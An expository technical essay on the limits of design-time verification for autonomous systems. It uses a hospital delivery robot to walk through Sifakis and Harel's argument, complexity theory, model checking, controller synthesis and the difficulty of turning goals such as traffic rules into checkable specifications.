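# Complexity limits on autonomous systems with changing goals and human operators

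## What autonomous systems are, and the argument that they cannot be fully checked

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of goals, in surroundings that change while it works. Familiar examples are driverless cars, delivery robots and software agents. People still set the goals, watch the system at work and step in when something goes wrong, so "autonomous" usually means that a system needs little supervision rather than none. For simpler control software, such as that used in aircraft and factories, engineers write down what the software must do and show that it does so before anyone relies on it. Sifakis and Harel (2023), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, argue that this method breaks down for autonomous systems taken as a whole. Their claim carries some weight because Joseph Sifakis shared the 2007 Turing Award for model checking,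 one of the main techniques for automating such checks.

### Agents, actions and goals

The agent is the part of an autonomous system that observes its environment, chooses actions and carries them out. The environment is everything that can affect the agent or that the agent can affect, such as walls, parked trolleys, other machines and passers-by. An operator is a person who supervises the agent and can instruct, correct, interrupt or replace it.

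One example of an autonomous system is a hospital delivery robot, a simplified version of the supply robot that Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2020), in *Autonomics*, imagine hurrying down a crowded corridor. It shares a floor of 20 by 20 grid cells with five moving people or trolleys. It has ten possible goals, including taking medicine to a ward, fetching a blood sample, recharging its battery and never touching a person. An operator can pause it, redirect it or give it a new task.

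Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, calls an action controllable if the agent chooses to perform it, and uncontrollable if the environment performs it regardless of what the agent chooses. For the robot, its own steps and stops are controllable, while a trolley rolling out of a side room and an operator's command are both uncontrollable. The robot has to allow for such events when it chooses its own actions.

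There are also two kinds of goals. An invariant goal is a condition that must hold at all times, such as not hitting anyone. A transient goal is a target, such as delivering a package, that the agent can drop once it has reached it. An agent needs both, because a robot that only had to avoid hitting people could stay on its charger forever, and a robot that only had to deliver a package would have no reason to brake for anyone.

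To explain planning, *Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2018) models the environment as a graph of states joined by actions, with one state marked Bad and another marked Target. Suppose Bad means that the robot and a trolley are in the same cell, and the robot must pass a doorway with a trolley waiting inside. If the robot stands in front of the doorway, the trolley can roll out and produce Bad, which the robot cannot control. The planner therefore removes that state. It then removes every state from which an uncontrollable action leads to a removed state, and repeats this until there are no more to remove. No uncontrollable action can take the robot out of the remaining states. The robot has a plan if its own actions can take it to Target without leaving them.

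When the graph is finite, algorithms can compute every plan that meets the goals. When it is infinite or too complicated, there is no guarantee that a plan exists, and designers settle for planning a limited number of steps ahead using rules of thumb.

### From the thermostat to the driverless car

Many machines run unattended but are not autonomous in this sense. Sifakis illustrates the distinction with a series of five examples.

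A thermostat reads one temperature and switches a heater on or off at two thresholds. It counts as automation because its designer wrote the entire controller in advance, its goal never changes, and its readings need no interpretation. An automatic train shuttle controls more equipment and carries passengers, but its inputs are still numbers such as position and speed. A controller fixed in advance usually keeps the shuttle safe, and the shuttle computes other commands as it runs to adapt to load and keep the ride comfortable.

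A chess-playing robot has no controller written out in advance, because no one could write down a reply to every position. Instead, it chooses among strategies as the game unfolds. Sifakis describes its environment as fully observable and controllable. "Controllable" seems to conflict with his 2026 paper, which uses an opponent's chess moves as an example of uncontrollable actions. It may be more accurate to say that the rules define every move the opponent could make. A soccer-playing robot has a harder task because it must extract the positions and speeds of the players and ball from moving images and make decisions under time pressure, though it still has a marked pitch and fixed rules.

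The number of vehicles and obstacles around a driverless car changes from moment to moment, and traffic rules are hard to formalise. The car's goals may also conflict with those of the cars around it, so they have to reach some agreement in real time.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. At levels 0 to 2, the driver is responsible and gets increasing assistance. At level 3, the car drives but a person must be ready to take over. At level 4, the car drives unaided within stated conditions, called its operational design domain, and at level 5 it drives anywhere. Sifakis and Harel object that the scale suggests even steps, even though the move from level 2 to level 3 shifts responsibility from the driver to the machine.

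### The agent's functions and what makes each one hard

Sifakis breaks autonomy into five functions. A person or a machine can perform each one, and the more functions the machine performs, the more autonomous the system is. He calls the difficulty of building these functions autonomic complexity, and each function poses its own difficulty.

Perception turns raw signals into usable information, such as whether the grey shape ahead is a trolley or a shadow. It is hard because the signals are noisy or ambiguous, there are many of them, and the system must interpret them in time.

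Reflection here means using perception to build and update a model of the environment. The hospital robot's model includes where each of the five movers is and where each could go next. But the robot has only partial knowledge. It cannot see through a closed door, so however carefully it is programmed, its model will not include the person behind it.

Goal management selects a set of goals that the agent can pursue together in its present situation. Ten possible goals have 1,024 subsets, and the choice among them may depend on priorities and on quantities such as battery charge.

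Planning computes the actions that will achieve the chosen goals. Its difficulty depends on the kind of goal. Avoiding a state is the simplest, reaching one is harder, and doing something optimally over a period can be harder still. Planning also gets harder the further ahead the agent must look. If the agent has two options at each step and the environment can respond to each in three ways, there are six possible continuations after one step and about 60 million after ten.

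In self-adaptation, an agent changes its goals, or how it chooses and plans, when circumstances shift. The difficulty is uncertainty from sources such as sudden changes in load, component failures and deliberate attacks.

The driverless car faces all of these difficulties and has to handle them under a deadline, while the chess robot faces only those of goals and planning. Sifakis and Harel describe the agent's functions as a repeating cycle, which might last about a tenth of a second for safe driving. A long-term goal such as reaching a destination may take hundreds of thousands of cycles, so the agent's choices in each cycle must be compatible with everything it has started but not finished.

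The list of difficulties has changed over the years, so the number five isn't special. The 2023 paper replaces self-adaptation with knowledge management and lists four difficulties, because it combines goal management and planning. By 2026 Sifakis describes three modules arranged around a store of knowledge. One perceives, one reacts to the outside world, and one monitors the agent's internal condition and creates new goals when, for example, the battery runs low. Autonomic complexity is a classification of engineering difficulties, not a measurable quantity. It is useful mainly for seeing why progress on one difficulty, such as image recognition, doesn't reduce the others.

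### Where the word "autonomic" comes from

In March 2001 Paul Horn, IBM's head of research, proposed in a keynote address at Harvard that computing systems should manage themselves, following high-level objectives set by their administrators. He called this autonomic computing, after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat and body temperature without conscious attention. That October, IBM warned in a manifesto that corporate software, which already ran to tens of millions of lines of code, was becoming too complicated for people to install, tune and maintain. Huebscher and McCann, in a survey of the field, credit IBM with the term, though some of the ideas were older.

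In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, Kephart and Chess (2003) describe a design in which each managed element, such as a database or a server, has an autonomic manager that runs a loop of monitoring, analysing, planning and executing. All four steps draw on shared knowledge, so the loop is usually abbreviated MAPE-K. According to IBM's slides *Autonomic Computing* (2004), monitoring collects details and organises them into situations, and analysis determines whether a situation calls for a change. Planning then works out the change and execution makes it.

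Kephart and Chess give the example of an accounting system that has just installed five new software modules. Within minutes, its automatic tests find faulty output in three of them. The system goes back to the old version, uses its log files and a map of module dependencies to infer which single module caused the faults, and sends a report to a human developer.

People supply the policies in this scheme, which manages machinery inside computers. Harel and colleagues think such a control loop is plainly not enough for a system that moves around in the open world. But Kephart and Chess already expected testing to be hard, because designers could no longer anticipate the environment of each element, and they thought it virtually impossible to build test systems as large and complex as the real ones. They suggested letting a new element work alongside an established, trusted one instead.

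### Specification, verification and testing

A specification is a statement of required behaviour precise enough to check a system against. "The robot never enters a cell that a person occupies" is a specification, at least once someone has defined what counts as a person and as occupying a cell. "The robot shall be considerate" is too vague to check.

Verification means showing that a model or program meets its specification in every case the specification covers. For the hospital robot, a verification program could start from the opening position, follow every possible action of the robot, the movers and the operator, and confirm that no sequence leads to a collision. The result is a proof, but the model may leave out something about the real hospital, such as a wet floor, and the specification may omit something that people turn out to care about.

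Testing means running the system, or a simulation of it, on selected cases and comparing what happens with what should happen. It covers only those cases, but it can reveal problems that no one thought to specify. Harel and colleagues recall the computer scientist Donald Knuth warning about a program because he had "only proved it correct, not tried it". Their own example is a vehicle that repeats its route so exactly that it wears a track in the floor. No proof would have caught this, because nobody had written a requirement against it.

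A passed test can also mislead. In one hypothetical test, a factory vehicle drives between two posts set barely wider apart than the vehicle. The testers would have to inspect what the vehicle perceived to know whether it judged the gap correctly or failed to recognise one of the posts.

### How hard a problem can be

Some obstacles to verification are practical, and a faster computer or a better idea may remove them, but others are mathematical. Complexity theory separates the two by measuring how much time or memory an algorithm needs as its input grows.

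A problem is in P if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Finding the shortest way across a grid with fixed obstacles is in P. For a problem in NP, a proposed solution is quick to check, though finding one may be slow. An example is deciding whether a robot can visit thirty wards and return within an hour. We can check a proposed round by adding up its times, but no known algorithm finds such a round quickly for every possible layout.

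PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with memory bounded by a power of *n*, however long it takes. A typical problem is looking a limited number of moves ahead against an opponent, for example to decide whether the robot has a step that leaves it another safe step whatever the trolley does next, and so on. A program can do this by following one line of play at a time and reusing the same memory for the next. Exponential time allows a number of steps that grows like 2 to the power *n*. Chess on an *n* by *n* board, with no limit on the length of the game, is among the hardest problems in that class. For *n* = 50, *n*² is only 2,500, while 2⁵⁰ steps would take 13 days on a machine that performs a billion a second, and each further unit of *n* doubles the time.

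A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer for every input, even with unlimited time and memory. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that determining whether an arbitrary program will ever stop is undecidable.

Each class in the sequence P, NP, PSPACE and exponential time contains the one before it. Mathematicians have proved that P is smaller than exponential time, but not that it is smaller than NP or even PSPACE. The hardest problems in exponential time therefore provably have no fast algorithm, while the same claim about the hardest problems in NP or PSPACE depends on a conjecture that nearly all specialists accept.

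These are worst-case results. They rule out a method that is both exact and fast on every input, but they do not show whether the inputs that arise in a hospital are hard ones. For example, deciding whether a logical formula has a solution is as hard as any problem in NP, yet commercial software routinely does this for formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables, because formulas from real engineering have structure that the hardest ones lack. The results also describe how difficulty grows with problem size, so they do not establish how hard the problem is at one fixed size, such as a 20 by 20 grid. Finally, the bounds do not apply to methods that are sometimes wrong or sometimes stop without an answer. Whether such a method is acceptable depends on who could be harmed when it fails.

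In verification, the size *n* measures the description of a system, and a short description can stand for an enormous number of states. Thirty yes-or-no variables, for example, describe more than a billion states. A verification program that checks every state therefore needs exponential time in the number of variables, even if it takes only one step per state. Engineers call this problem state explosion.

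### The argument in five premises

Harel, Marron and Sifakis argue across their papers that an autonomous system cannot be fully checked in advance. They do not number the steps of the argument, but it can be divided into five premises.

1. The environment has too many cases to enumerate. New kinds of objects and events appear after the designers have finished, and the combinations of old and new ones grow exponentially, as Harel and colleagues point out. Conventional safety engineering lists the hazards and provides a remedy for each. Sifakis and Harel cite one catalogue for driverless vehicles that already runs to 176 types of hazard, and they consider the approach prohibitive for most of the risks an autonomous system faces.

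2. People state goals incompletely, and the goals conflict. Harel and colleagues describe a delivery vehicle at a chemical plant. The owner would like it to ignore a stop sign, carefully, when a delivery is very urgent. The manufacturer, thinking of its liability, has programmed it to obey the law without exception. They doubt that the people concerned can prescribe in advance what such a system should do in each case.

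3. Goals change during operation. A worker who gets new instructions halfway through a job mostly copes. An autonomous system must do the same, and a check made against the old goals need not cover the new ones, or the switch from one to the other.

4. People's behaviour is part of the system, and it resists modelling. Some of these people are operators. Many are bystanders over whom the system's owner has no authority. A worker who has dropped a contact lens wants the approaching vehicle to stop immediately; another needs to call it back because it has picked up the wrong package. People also learn, and alter their behaviour once they have seen how the machine behaves.

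5. Testing cannot fill the gap. Sifakis and Harel regard simulation and testing as the only realistic way to assess a whole autonomous system, so this premise does not say that testing is pointless. It says that testing stops short of a guarantee. One simulated mile may teach far more than another, and there is no accepted measure of how much of the relevant territory a set of tests has covered. Meanwhile the standard is severe: Sifakis puts the tolerable failure rate for safety-critical tasks at around 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one failure in 100 million hours.

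The conclusion is that no design-time check guarantees the whole system.

The argument rules out only design-time guarantees for the whole system. It still allows runtime assurance, in which a monitor hands control to a simpler trusted controller before the system breaks a safety limit, and evidence that failure is unlikely. Sifakis and Harel also accept that engineers can prove things about parts, such as a collision-avoidance routine, under stated conditions. But safe parts need not add up to a safe whole. In their example, four cars arrive together at a four-way stop. Each follows the right-of-way rule exactly and waits for another, so none of them ever moves.

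Sifakis and Harel also give a shorter argument for the same conclusion. They note that verification becomes undecidable for systems built to a fixed pattern from an arbitrary number of components, even when each component has only finitely many states. They conclude that formal verification of the global properties of autonomous systems "is not feasible". This does not follow, because the undecidability result only rules out a single method that would settle every such family of systems at every size. Engineers might still verify one particular system, or one well-behaved family. The hospital robot, with five movers on 400 cells, is finite, so a program could in principle check all of its states and stop. If no guarantee is possible for the robot, the reasons must come from the five premises.

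## How a changing environment multiplies the cases to check

Premise 1 is that an autonomous system's environment has too many cases to enumerate. The hospital robot is a fair test of this premise because its floor is small and its model is finite. If engineers can avoid this problem anywhere, they should be able to avoid it there.

### Counting the hospital floor

The robot and the five movers each occupy one of 400 cells, which gives 400⁶, or about 4.1 × 10¹⁵, arrangements. A program that examined a billion arrangements a second would take 47 days to check them all, and would need 512 terabytes of memory to store one bit per arrangement marking whether it had been checked. A large hospital group could pay for that, but one more trolley would multiply the count by 400, and the program would then take 52 years. Ten doors that may be open or shut multiply the count by a further 1,024, and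 the battery charge, the packages on board and the robot's current task each multiply it again.

Looking ahead from a single arrangement seems to require checking even more cases. Suppose each of the six can stay put or step in one of four directions. Each step then has 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations of moves, and a tree of every possible ten-step sequence of moves has 5⁶⁰ branches, about 8.7 × 10⁴¹.

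A program can do far less work than that figure implies if it merges branches that end in the same arrangement. For example, a trolley that goes left and then right is back where it started. After ten steps each mover must be in one of at most 221 cells, so the branches lead to at most 221⁶, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁴, different arrangements. Checking a billion of these a second would still take more than a day, and a robot that has to react as fast as a driverless car has about a tenth of a second.

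### Planning as a game

Sifakis describes the agent and its environment as players in a game, each with its own moves. Removing the unsafe states, as in his example of Bad and Target, does not ensure that the robot reaches Target, because the environment may be able to block the robot indefinitely without hitting it.

*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard calculation for reaching a target against an opponent, which works backwards from the target. The planner starts with the set R₀ = {Target} and repeatedly computes Rᵢ = Rᵢ₋₁ ∪ Pre(Rᵢ₋₁), where Pre(R) contains every state from which the robot can answer any move of the environment with a move into R. It stops when the set no longer grows. If the planner does this on the graph without the unsafe states, and the final set includes the robot's present state, then the robot can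 force its way to Target while avoiding Bad. Otherwise no plan can guarantee both.

The set can grow at most as many times as there are states, so the calculation is fast relative to the size of the graph. But the graph may have 4.1 × 10¹⁵ states, and treating the environment as an opponent can also be too pessimistic. Suppose the robot and the trolleys take turns on an open floor, detect each other, and move at most one cell at a time. A single trolley chasing the robot will never catch it unless it starts within reach, but two working together can always trap it, a problem mathematicians study as the game of cops and robbers. Real trolleys do not chase robots, but a planner that allows for hostile ones will report that no safe plan exists on a floor with five of them.

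Designers have to assume something about how other moving objects behave before they can get a plan. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues show this with a driverless car that must turn left across the path of an oncoming car. Without any assumption about the oncoming car, no plan can guarantee the turn, because that car could enter the junction and stay there forever. If the planner assumes that the oncoming car will always clear the junction eventually, the driverless car can wait for it to pass and then turn, but this plan is guaranteed to work only if the assumption is correct.

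### Checking a controller and computing one

Engineers often write requirements in linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for describing programs. It adds the words "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. "Always no collision" expresses an invariant goal, and "eventually delivered" expresses a transient one. "Always, if an operator sends a pause command, the robot eventually stops" combines the two.

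Model checking decides whether every possible run of a finished model, including the robot's control program, satisfies such a formula. The checker first builds a small machine, or automaton, that recognises runs that violate the formula. It then pairs the model's states with the automaton's and searches the pairs for a reachable loop that represents a violation. If it finds one, the path into the loop is a counterexample that an engineer can replay. Otherwise, the formula holds in every run of the model.

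The search takes time proportional to the number of model states times a factor that can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. Most requirements are short, so the number of states is usually the bottleneck. The problem is PSPACE-complete if the model has finitely many states and includes everything the environment may do. This holds even when the input is a compact description in variables rather than a full list of states.

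Checking even a tiny model can reveal a serious fault. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe Alice, a driverless vehicle that the California Institute of Technology built for a 2007 race, the DARPA Urban Challenge. One of its programs received emergency commands to pause, run or shut down. Model checking showed that an early version could fail to respond to a command. The program read the latest command only at the start of each cycle, so if the organisers sent "pause" in the middle of a cycle and "run" immediately afterwards, Alice would miss the "pause" and keep driving. The engineers fixed this by storing the commands in a queue. A road test would have caught the fault only if someone had sent both commands within a single cycle.

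Synthesis, which is more ambitious, starts from the formula and computes a controller that satisfies it whatever the environment does, or reports that none exists. Pnueli and Rosner proved in 1989 that this takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. One exponential comes from turning the formula into an automaton, and the other from making that automaton deterministic, so that each sequence of inputs leads to exactly one state. If a formula of length n took exactly 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps, then at a billion steps a second, a formula of length 5 would take about four seconds and a formula of length 6 would take 585 years. Unlike the hardness of PSPACE problems, this result does not depend on an unproved conjecture. It assumes a single controller that reads every input correctly, which is a favorable assumption for a robot.

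### Hidden information

A real robot cannot see through doors, so it has to plan for everything that might be behind them. If it loses sight of one mover completely, that mover could be in any of 400 cells. As the robot rules out cells, it has to track the set that remains, and 400 cells have 2⁴⁰⁰ (about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰) subsets. Most of these never come up in practice, but a general method has to allow for them. The robot also faces a new kind of decision, such as whether to spend time looking round a corner before it moves.

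Probabilities make this even harder. In the usual model, a partially observable Markov decision process, the planner is given the probability that each action leads to each state and that each state produces each sensor reading. It must decide whether some plan succeeds with at least a given probability. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that this problem is PSPACE-complete if the plan has a fixed number of steps, no greater than the number of states. Madani, Hanks and Condon showed in 1999 that it is undecidable if the plan may run forever. Each sensor reading can change the probabilities the robot assigns to the states, so over unlimited time it can reach infinitely many combinations of probabilities, and no algorithm can always determine when it has considered enough of them. A robot whose battery lasts eight hours can avoid the undecidable case by planning for only those eight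 hours, but the finite problem is still hard to solve.

Hidden information causes a different problem when several controllers have to cooperate. Suppose that two delivery robots work in separate wings, each sees only its own corridors, and they cannot exchange messages. Pnueli and Rosner proved in 1990 that no algorithm can decide, for every specification, whether there are programs with which such a pair would satisfy it. Each robot has information the other lacks, so it must act on estimates of the other's estimates. If one robot sees everything the other sees, the problem becomes decidable, though it can still require a very large amount of computation. If the robots share all their observations immediately, they amount to a single controller.

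Tools for planning with hidden information are getting faster. *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026) covers tasks that finish, such as a delivery, and uses a version of temporal logic for runs of finite length. On three families of small games, its tool was on average between 28 and 127 times as fast as the best version of an earlier tool. However, when running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem, slightly larger problems can cancel even a hundredfold speedup. On the hospital floor, one extra trolley would more than cancel it for a program that lists every arrangement.

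### An unknown number of movers

The number of movers has so far been fixed at five, but in a real corridor it changes all the time, as it does around the driverless car in Sifakis's comparison. A proof for five movers does not automatically cover six. In the pursuit game, for example, the robot is safe with one hostile trolley but not with two. Checking each number in turn can't cover every case, because there is always a larger number.

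Apt and Kozen proved in 1986 that no general algorithm can decide whether a property holds for every member of a family of systems, even when each member has finitely many states. The family has one system for each number of components, and the algorithm is given a description of the whole family. This is because an engineer can design a family whose *n*th member imitates a computer program for *n* steps. Each member is easy to check, but proving that no member ever reaches the end of the program requires determining whether the program runs forever, which Turing proved undecidable.

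Decidable special cases show how far this result is from supporting Sifakis and Harel's claim that verifying whole autonomous systems is not feasible. Some families have a cutoff, a size such that if the property holds for every size up to it, the property holds for all sizes. Emerson and Namjoshi found such cutoffs in 1995 for token rings, in which components sit in a circle and pass round a token that gives its holder permission to act. The cutoff is between two and five components, depending on the kind of property, so checking rings of up to five components is enough to verify rings of any size. The theorem applies only if the components are identical and finite-state, the token carries no data, and the property does not refer to the exact next step.

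Sifakis and Harel say undecidability begins with architectures that have an arbitrary number of components, and they give the token ring as one example. Their only citation for the undecidability is a 2015 book by Bloem and colleagues, *Decidability of Parameterized Verification*, which covers both decidable and undecidable cases.

They could reply that driverless cars are very different from token rings, since they classify autonomous vehicles as the most complicated type of architecture, in which components appear and disappear, move about, and follow different rules depending on their position. Known cutoff theorems don't cover a crowd of pedestrians, who are neither identical nor finite-state. That is a good reason to expect difficulty, but it is a judgement about present methods, and the theorem does not establish it. Some properties are also easy to prove for any number of movers. "The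 robot never steps into a cell that its sensors report as occupied" depends on one cell at a time, so the proof doesn't depend on the number of movers. Properties such as "the robot always reaches the ward" are much less likely to be provable this way, because every additional mover can block the robot's path.

### Avoiding the worst case

All these results concern the hardest inputs. Engineers have found several ways to exploit the structure of easier ones.

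Symbolic model checking stores a formula that describes a set of states instead of listing its members. The short formula "the robot is in the third row" covers about 2 × 10¹⁴ arrangements of the hospital floor. The checker can compute everything reachable from such a set in a single operation. It usually stores the formulas as binary decision diagrams, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions in which identical parts appear only once. By 1990 Burch and colleagues had checked models with more than 10²⁰ states this way, so size alone does not put the hospital's 4.1 × 10¹⁵ states out of reach. However, the diagrams stay small only if the states follow a regular pattern and the questions are in a good order. For some systems, the diagrams grow exponentially whatever order the questions are in.

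Another method, partial-order reduction, saves work when events do not affect each other. If six movers in separate corridors each take one step, they can do so in 720 different orders, all with the same result, so the checker needs to follow only one.

Abstraction reduces the number of states by leaving out detail. For example, the model could record only whether each mover is next to the robot, within five cells of it, or further away, instead of recording the mover's exact cell. Five movers then have 243 combinations instead of about 10¹³, and with the robot's own cell included the model has 97,200 states. The simplified model must allow everything that the detailed one allows, so it has to allow a mover that is "within five cells" to arrive next to the robot at the next step, even if the mover is really five cells away. If no run of the simplified model ends in a collision, no run of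 the detailed model does. But the simplified model may contain collisions that could never happen, and engineers then have to put some of the detail back.

For synthesis, the most useful shortcut has been to restrict the kind of requirement. Piterman and colleagues showed in 2006 how to handle a fragment of temporal logic called GR(1), short for generalised reactivity of rank 1. Its central formulas say that if certain things keep happening in the environment, then certain things keep happening in the system:

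(□◇p₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇pₘ) ⟹ (□◇q₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇qₙ)

Here □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually", so □◇ means "again and again". For the hospital robot, p₁ might be "the lift is free", q₁ "the robot is at the pharmacy", and q₂ "the robot is on the ward". Designers can also add starting conditions and rules about which moves are legal. The method avoids the double exponential by working directly on the graph of the game instead of building the huge deterministic automaton. Its running time is proportional to *nm* times the cube of the number of states.

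That is polynomial in the number of states, but that number still grows exponentially with the number of variables. The cube of the hospital's 4.1 × 10¹⁵ states is about 7 × 10⁴⁶. GR(1) also cannot express some requirements, such as "the robot eventually returns to its dock and stays there for good".

Planning a short distance ahead and then replanning can reduce the number of states to consider. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a simulated car on a road network of 282 cells, each of which may or may not contain an obstacle. The whole problem has about 10⁸⁷ states. The designers arranged the states by distance from the goal and gave the car a series of short problems, each of which only required it to get somewhat closer. None of these had more than 4,608 states, the number nine cells would give, and an ordinary laptop solved each in about 1.5 seconds.

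Looking only a few steps ahead could easily lead the car into a dead end. To prevent this, the designers found a condition that holds at the start, that every short plan preserves, and that ensures the next short problem has a solution. The condition was roughly that obstacles never surround the car, and that the car leaves its lane only if something blocks it. Under mild assumptions about the obstacles, the series of short plans then provably meets the original requirement, unlike plans that rely on rules of thumb. But someone who knows the problem has to find the condition, and a suitable one may not exist even if the full problem has a solution.

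### What current tools can solve

The best evidence on typical difficulty comes from SYNTCOMP, an annual competition for synthesis tools. *SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026) compares four tools on the 1,585 temporal-logic benchmarks of the 2025 competition. All four tools solved 924 benchmarks in under ten seconds, and no tool could solve another 128 within 30 minutes. The paper's own tool, also called SemML 2.0, decided whether a controller exists for 1,412 benchmarks (89 per cent) and built a circuit or a counterexample for 1,375.

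The tool does so well on a doubly exponential problem because it seldom has to build the whole automaton, and often a small part is enough. It alternates between building a piece and checking whether what it has built is enough to decide who wins the game, using a machine-learning model to guide which piece it builds next. Bad guidance slows the tool down but cannot make the answer wrong.

*Natural Synthesis* (2026) uses a general-purpose language model to write a circuit from the specification. A model checker tests the circuit against the specification, and any counterexample goes back to the language model for another attempt. With two rounds of feedback, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 1,467 of 1,586 benchmarks, while the winner of the 2025 competition solved 1,297. The real gap is probably smaller, because SemML 2.0 has also overtaken the winner since then, and the experiments used different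 computers and time limits. The benchmarks are also public, so some of them may have been in the model's training data, although the experimenters removed names and comments.

The guarantee doesn't depend on trusting the language model, because only circuits that pass the check count as solutions. In effect, a good guess replaces the doubly exponential search, leaving only the computation needed for model checking. The paper lists model checking as a bottleneck for future work.

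One of the benchmarks describes a detector that must report when 27 clients have all finished, and it has 2²⁷ (about 134 million) possible inputs at each step. By comparison, describing where everything is on the hospital floor takes 52 yes-or-no variables. The detector is very regular, however, because it treats every client alike. *Natural Synthesis* also gives results for a harder group of 57 specifications at the largest sizes in the competition. The best conventional tools solved only 19 of these, while the two language models tested averaged 38 and 41.

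The same experiments included the undecidable version of the problem, in which a single design must work for any number of clients. With feedback, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved an average of 38 out of 57 cases. Here, "solved" means only that the model checker verified the design for particular numbers of clients, up to the largest in the competition, so the design could still fail with one more client. Where a cutoff theorem applies, the same finite set of checks would prove the design correct for any number of clients.

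Splitting a specification into parts can also help. *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (2025) reports that a tool built on this idea outperformed four leading tools on a set of 3,380 problems. But 3,200 of them were random formulas, which may have little in common with a hospital's requirements.

These benchmark results show that worst-case complexity poorly predicts how a tool will perform on a particular specification, and that a large number of states does not by itself make a system impossible to check. None of the results comes from a whole autonomous system.

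### What the model leaves out

These tools do not address the second part of Premise 1, that new kinds of objects and events appear after the designers have finished. Checking a model faster does not add what its designers did not foresee. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), written for a working group of the engineering society IEEE, points out that unknown aspects of an environment cannot be modelled, so designers have to rely on their expectations of what could happen. It adds that autonomous systems usually keep a simplified model of their surroundings, and that it is unclear how to verify that such a model matches reality.

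In the hospital model, every mover travels at most one cell per step. The model therefore excludes a child riding a trolley down a ramp at three cells per step, and a proof about slower movers does not cover her. The designers could add fast trolleys after learning of this case, but they would be responding to one surprise after another.

Designers could also try to cover every surprise in advance by letting anything appear in any free cell at any time. The model would then include the child, but it would also include a trolley that appears next to the robot and hits it at the next step, so no plan could guarantee safety, even for a robot that never moved. To get any guarantee, designers have to rule out some events, and the guarantee does not cover those events. The first premise is therefore strongest where new things can enter the environment. Warehouse operators can make their assumptions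 true by keeping people out and limiting vehicle speeds, but the operators of a public corridor have far less control over who enters.

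## Stating goals and settling conflicts between them

Premise 2 is that people state goals incompletely and that the goals conflict. An incomplete specification leaves out something people want, so a system can meet it and still misbehave. Goals can conflict even when the specification is complete, because the system may be unable to do everything people want. Engineers have good methods for handling conflicts once someone has decided what matters most. But people often leave that decision out of the specification, so incompleteness causes much of the trouble with conflicts.

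### From an aim to a checkable condition

*On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) uses a rule from Britain's Highway Code to show why traffic regulations do not work as specifications for machines. The rule is that after overtaking, drivers should move back to the left as soon as they can, but without cutting in. A person understands this, but a verification program would need a definition of how many metres ahead of the overtaken car counts as cutting in, and of how that distance changes with speed and rain. Learner drivers spend much of their lessons on special cases like this, and much of the driving test assesses whether they interpret the rules as other drivers do, but no one has written down what they learn in a form that a program can check.

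Under another rule, drivers should not pull out in a way that makes someone else slow down. Whether a car obeys it depends partly on the other driver, so the specification relies on an assumption about how other people drive, as does the plan for turning left across traffic.

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, a 2019 paper from the self-driving car company nuTonomy, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues try to make traffic rules precise by replacing each one with a violation score. The score is zero for full compliance and rises as the breach gets worse. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, they discuss three possible scores. The simplest is 1 if the car ever reaches the limit and 0 otherwise. The second is the time the car spends above the limit, and the third multiplies that time by the car's largest excess speed.

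The choice of score can change which car is judged worse. Suppose the limit is 45 km/h. Car A spends 10 seconds above it and peaks at 50 km/h, while car B spends 4 seconds above it and peaks at 65 km/h. The simplest score records only whether a car broke the limit, so it treats them alike. The second counts the seconds above the limit, giving A 10 and B 4, so A is worse. The third multiplies those seconds by the peak excess speed, giving A 50 and B 80, so B is worse. The speed limit doesn't determine which score is right, so whoever formalises the rule has to decide.

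The company's production code had about 15 rules for driving in a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the driving rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. Writing 200 rules is a modest task by the standards of commercial software, but it is much harder to know that the list is complete.

Correct behavior also depends on context. A hospital robot should normally stop when people come close, but if it is blocking a doorway in front of a resuscitation team, it should move out of the way. Adding an exception for emergencies means defining an emergency, and that definition may need its own exceptions. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on a series of workshops, calls the lack of unambiguous requirements a significant bottleneck for verification. It also describes two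 requirements that conflict. Engineers can trace failures more easily if a system always does the same thing in the same state, whatever the context, but some circumstances call for calculated risks.

Some components have no written requirements. An image recogniser learns what a person looks like from labelled examples because no one can define a person's appearance in terms of pixels. Abeywickrama and colleagues point out a similar problem in medicine, where experts have never fully spelled out how they read a scan. A program that learns to detect COVID-19 from X-rays can score well by using irrelevant features of the images instead of signs of the disease. The training examples serve as a kind of specification, but they do not specify which features matter. Sifakis concluded in 2018 that engineers have to treat learned components as black boxes because they cannot model the behaviour of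 these components as they would that of other software.

### Three ways to instruct a system

In 2004 Jeffrey Kephart and William Walsh of IBM distinguished three kinds of policy, or instruction, that leave different amounts of work to the system. An action policy specifies what to do in a given situation, such as "if the battery is below 20 per cent, go to the charger". A goal policy specifies a condition to achieve, such as "keep the battery above 20 per cent", and the system works out how. A utility policy assigns a number to every possible state, and the system chooses the action that leads to the highest-numbered state.

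Whoever writes an action policy must foresee each situation and know the right response. Action policies can also conflict. Suppose the hospital robot has a second policy, "if a ward requests urgent medicine, go to the pharmacy". A request that arrives when the battery is at 15 per cent triggers both policies, and neither specifies which one the robot should follow.

Goal policies spare the policy's author from working out responses, but they divide states only into acceptable and unacceptable. If the robot cannot reach any acceptable state, the policy gives it no basis for choosing among the unacceptable ones. Under the goal "deliver by noon", arriving a minute late is as bad as arriving three hours late.

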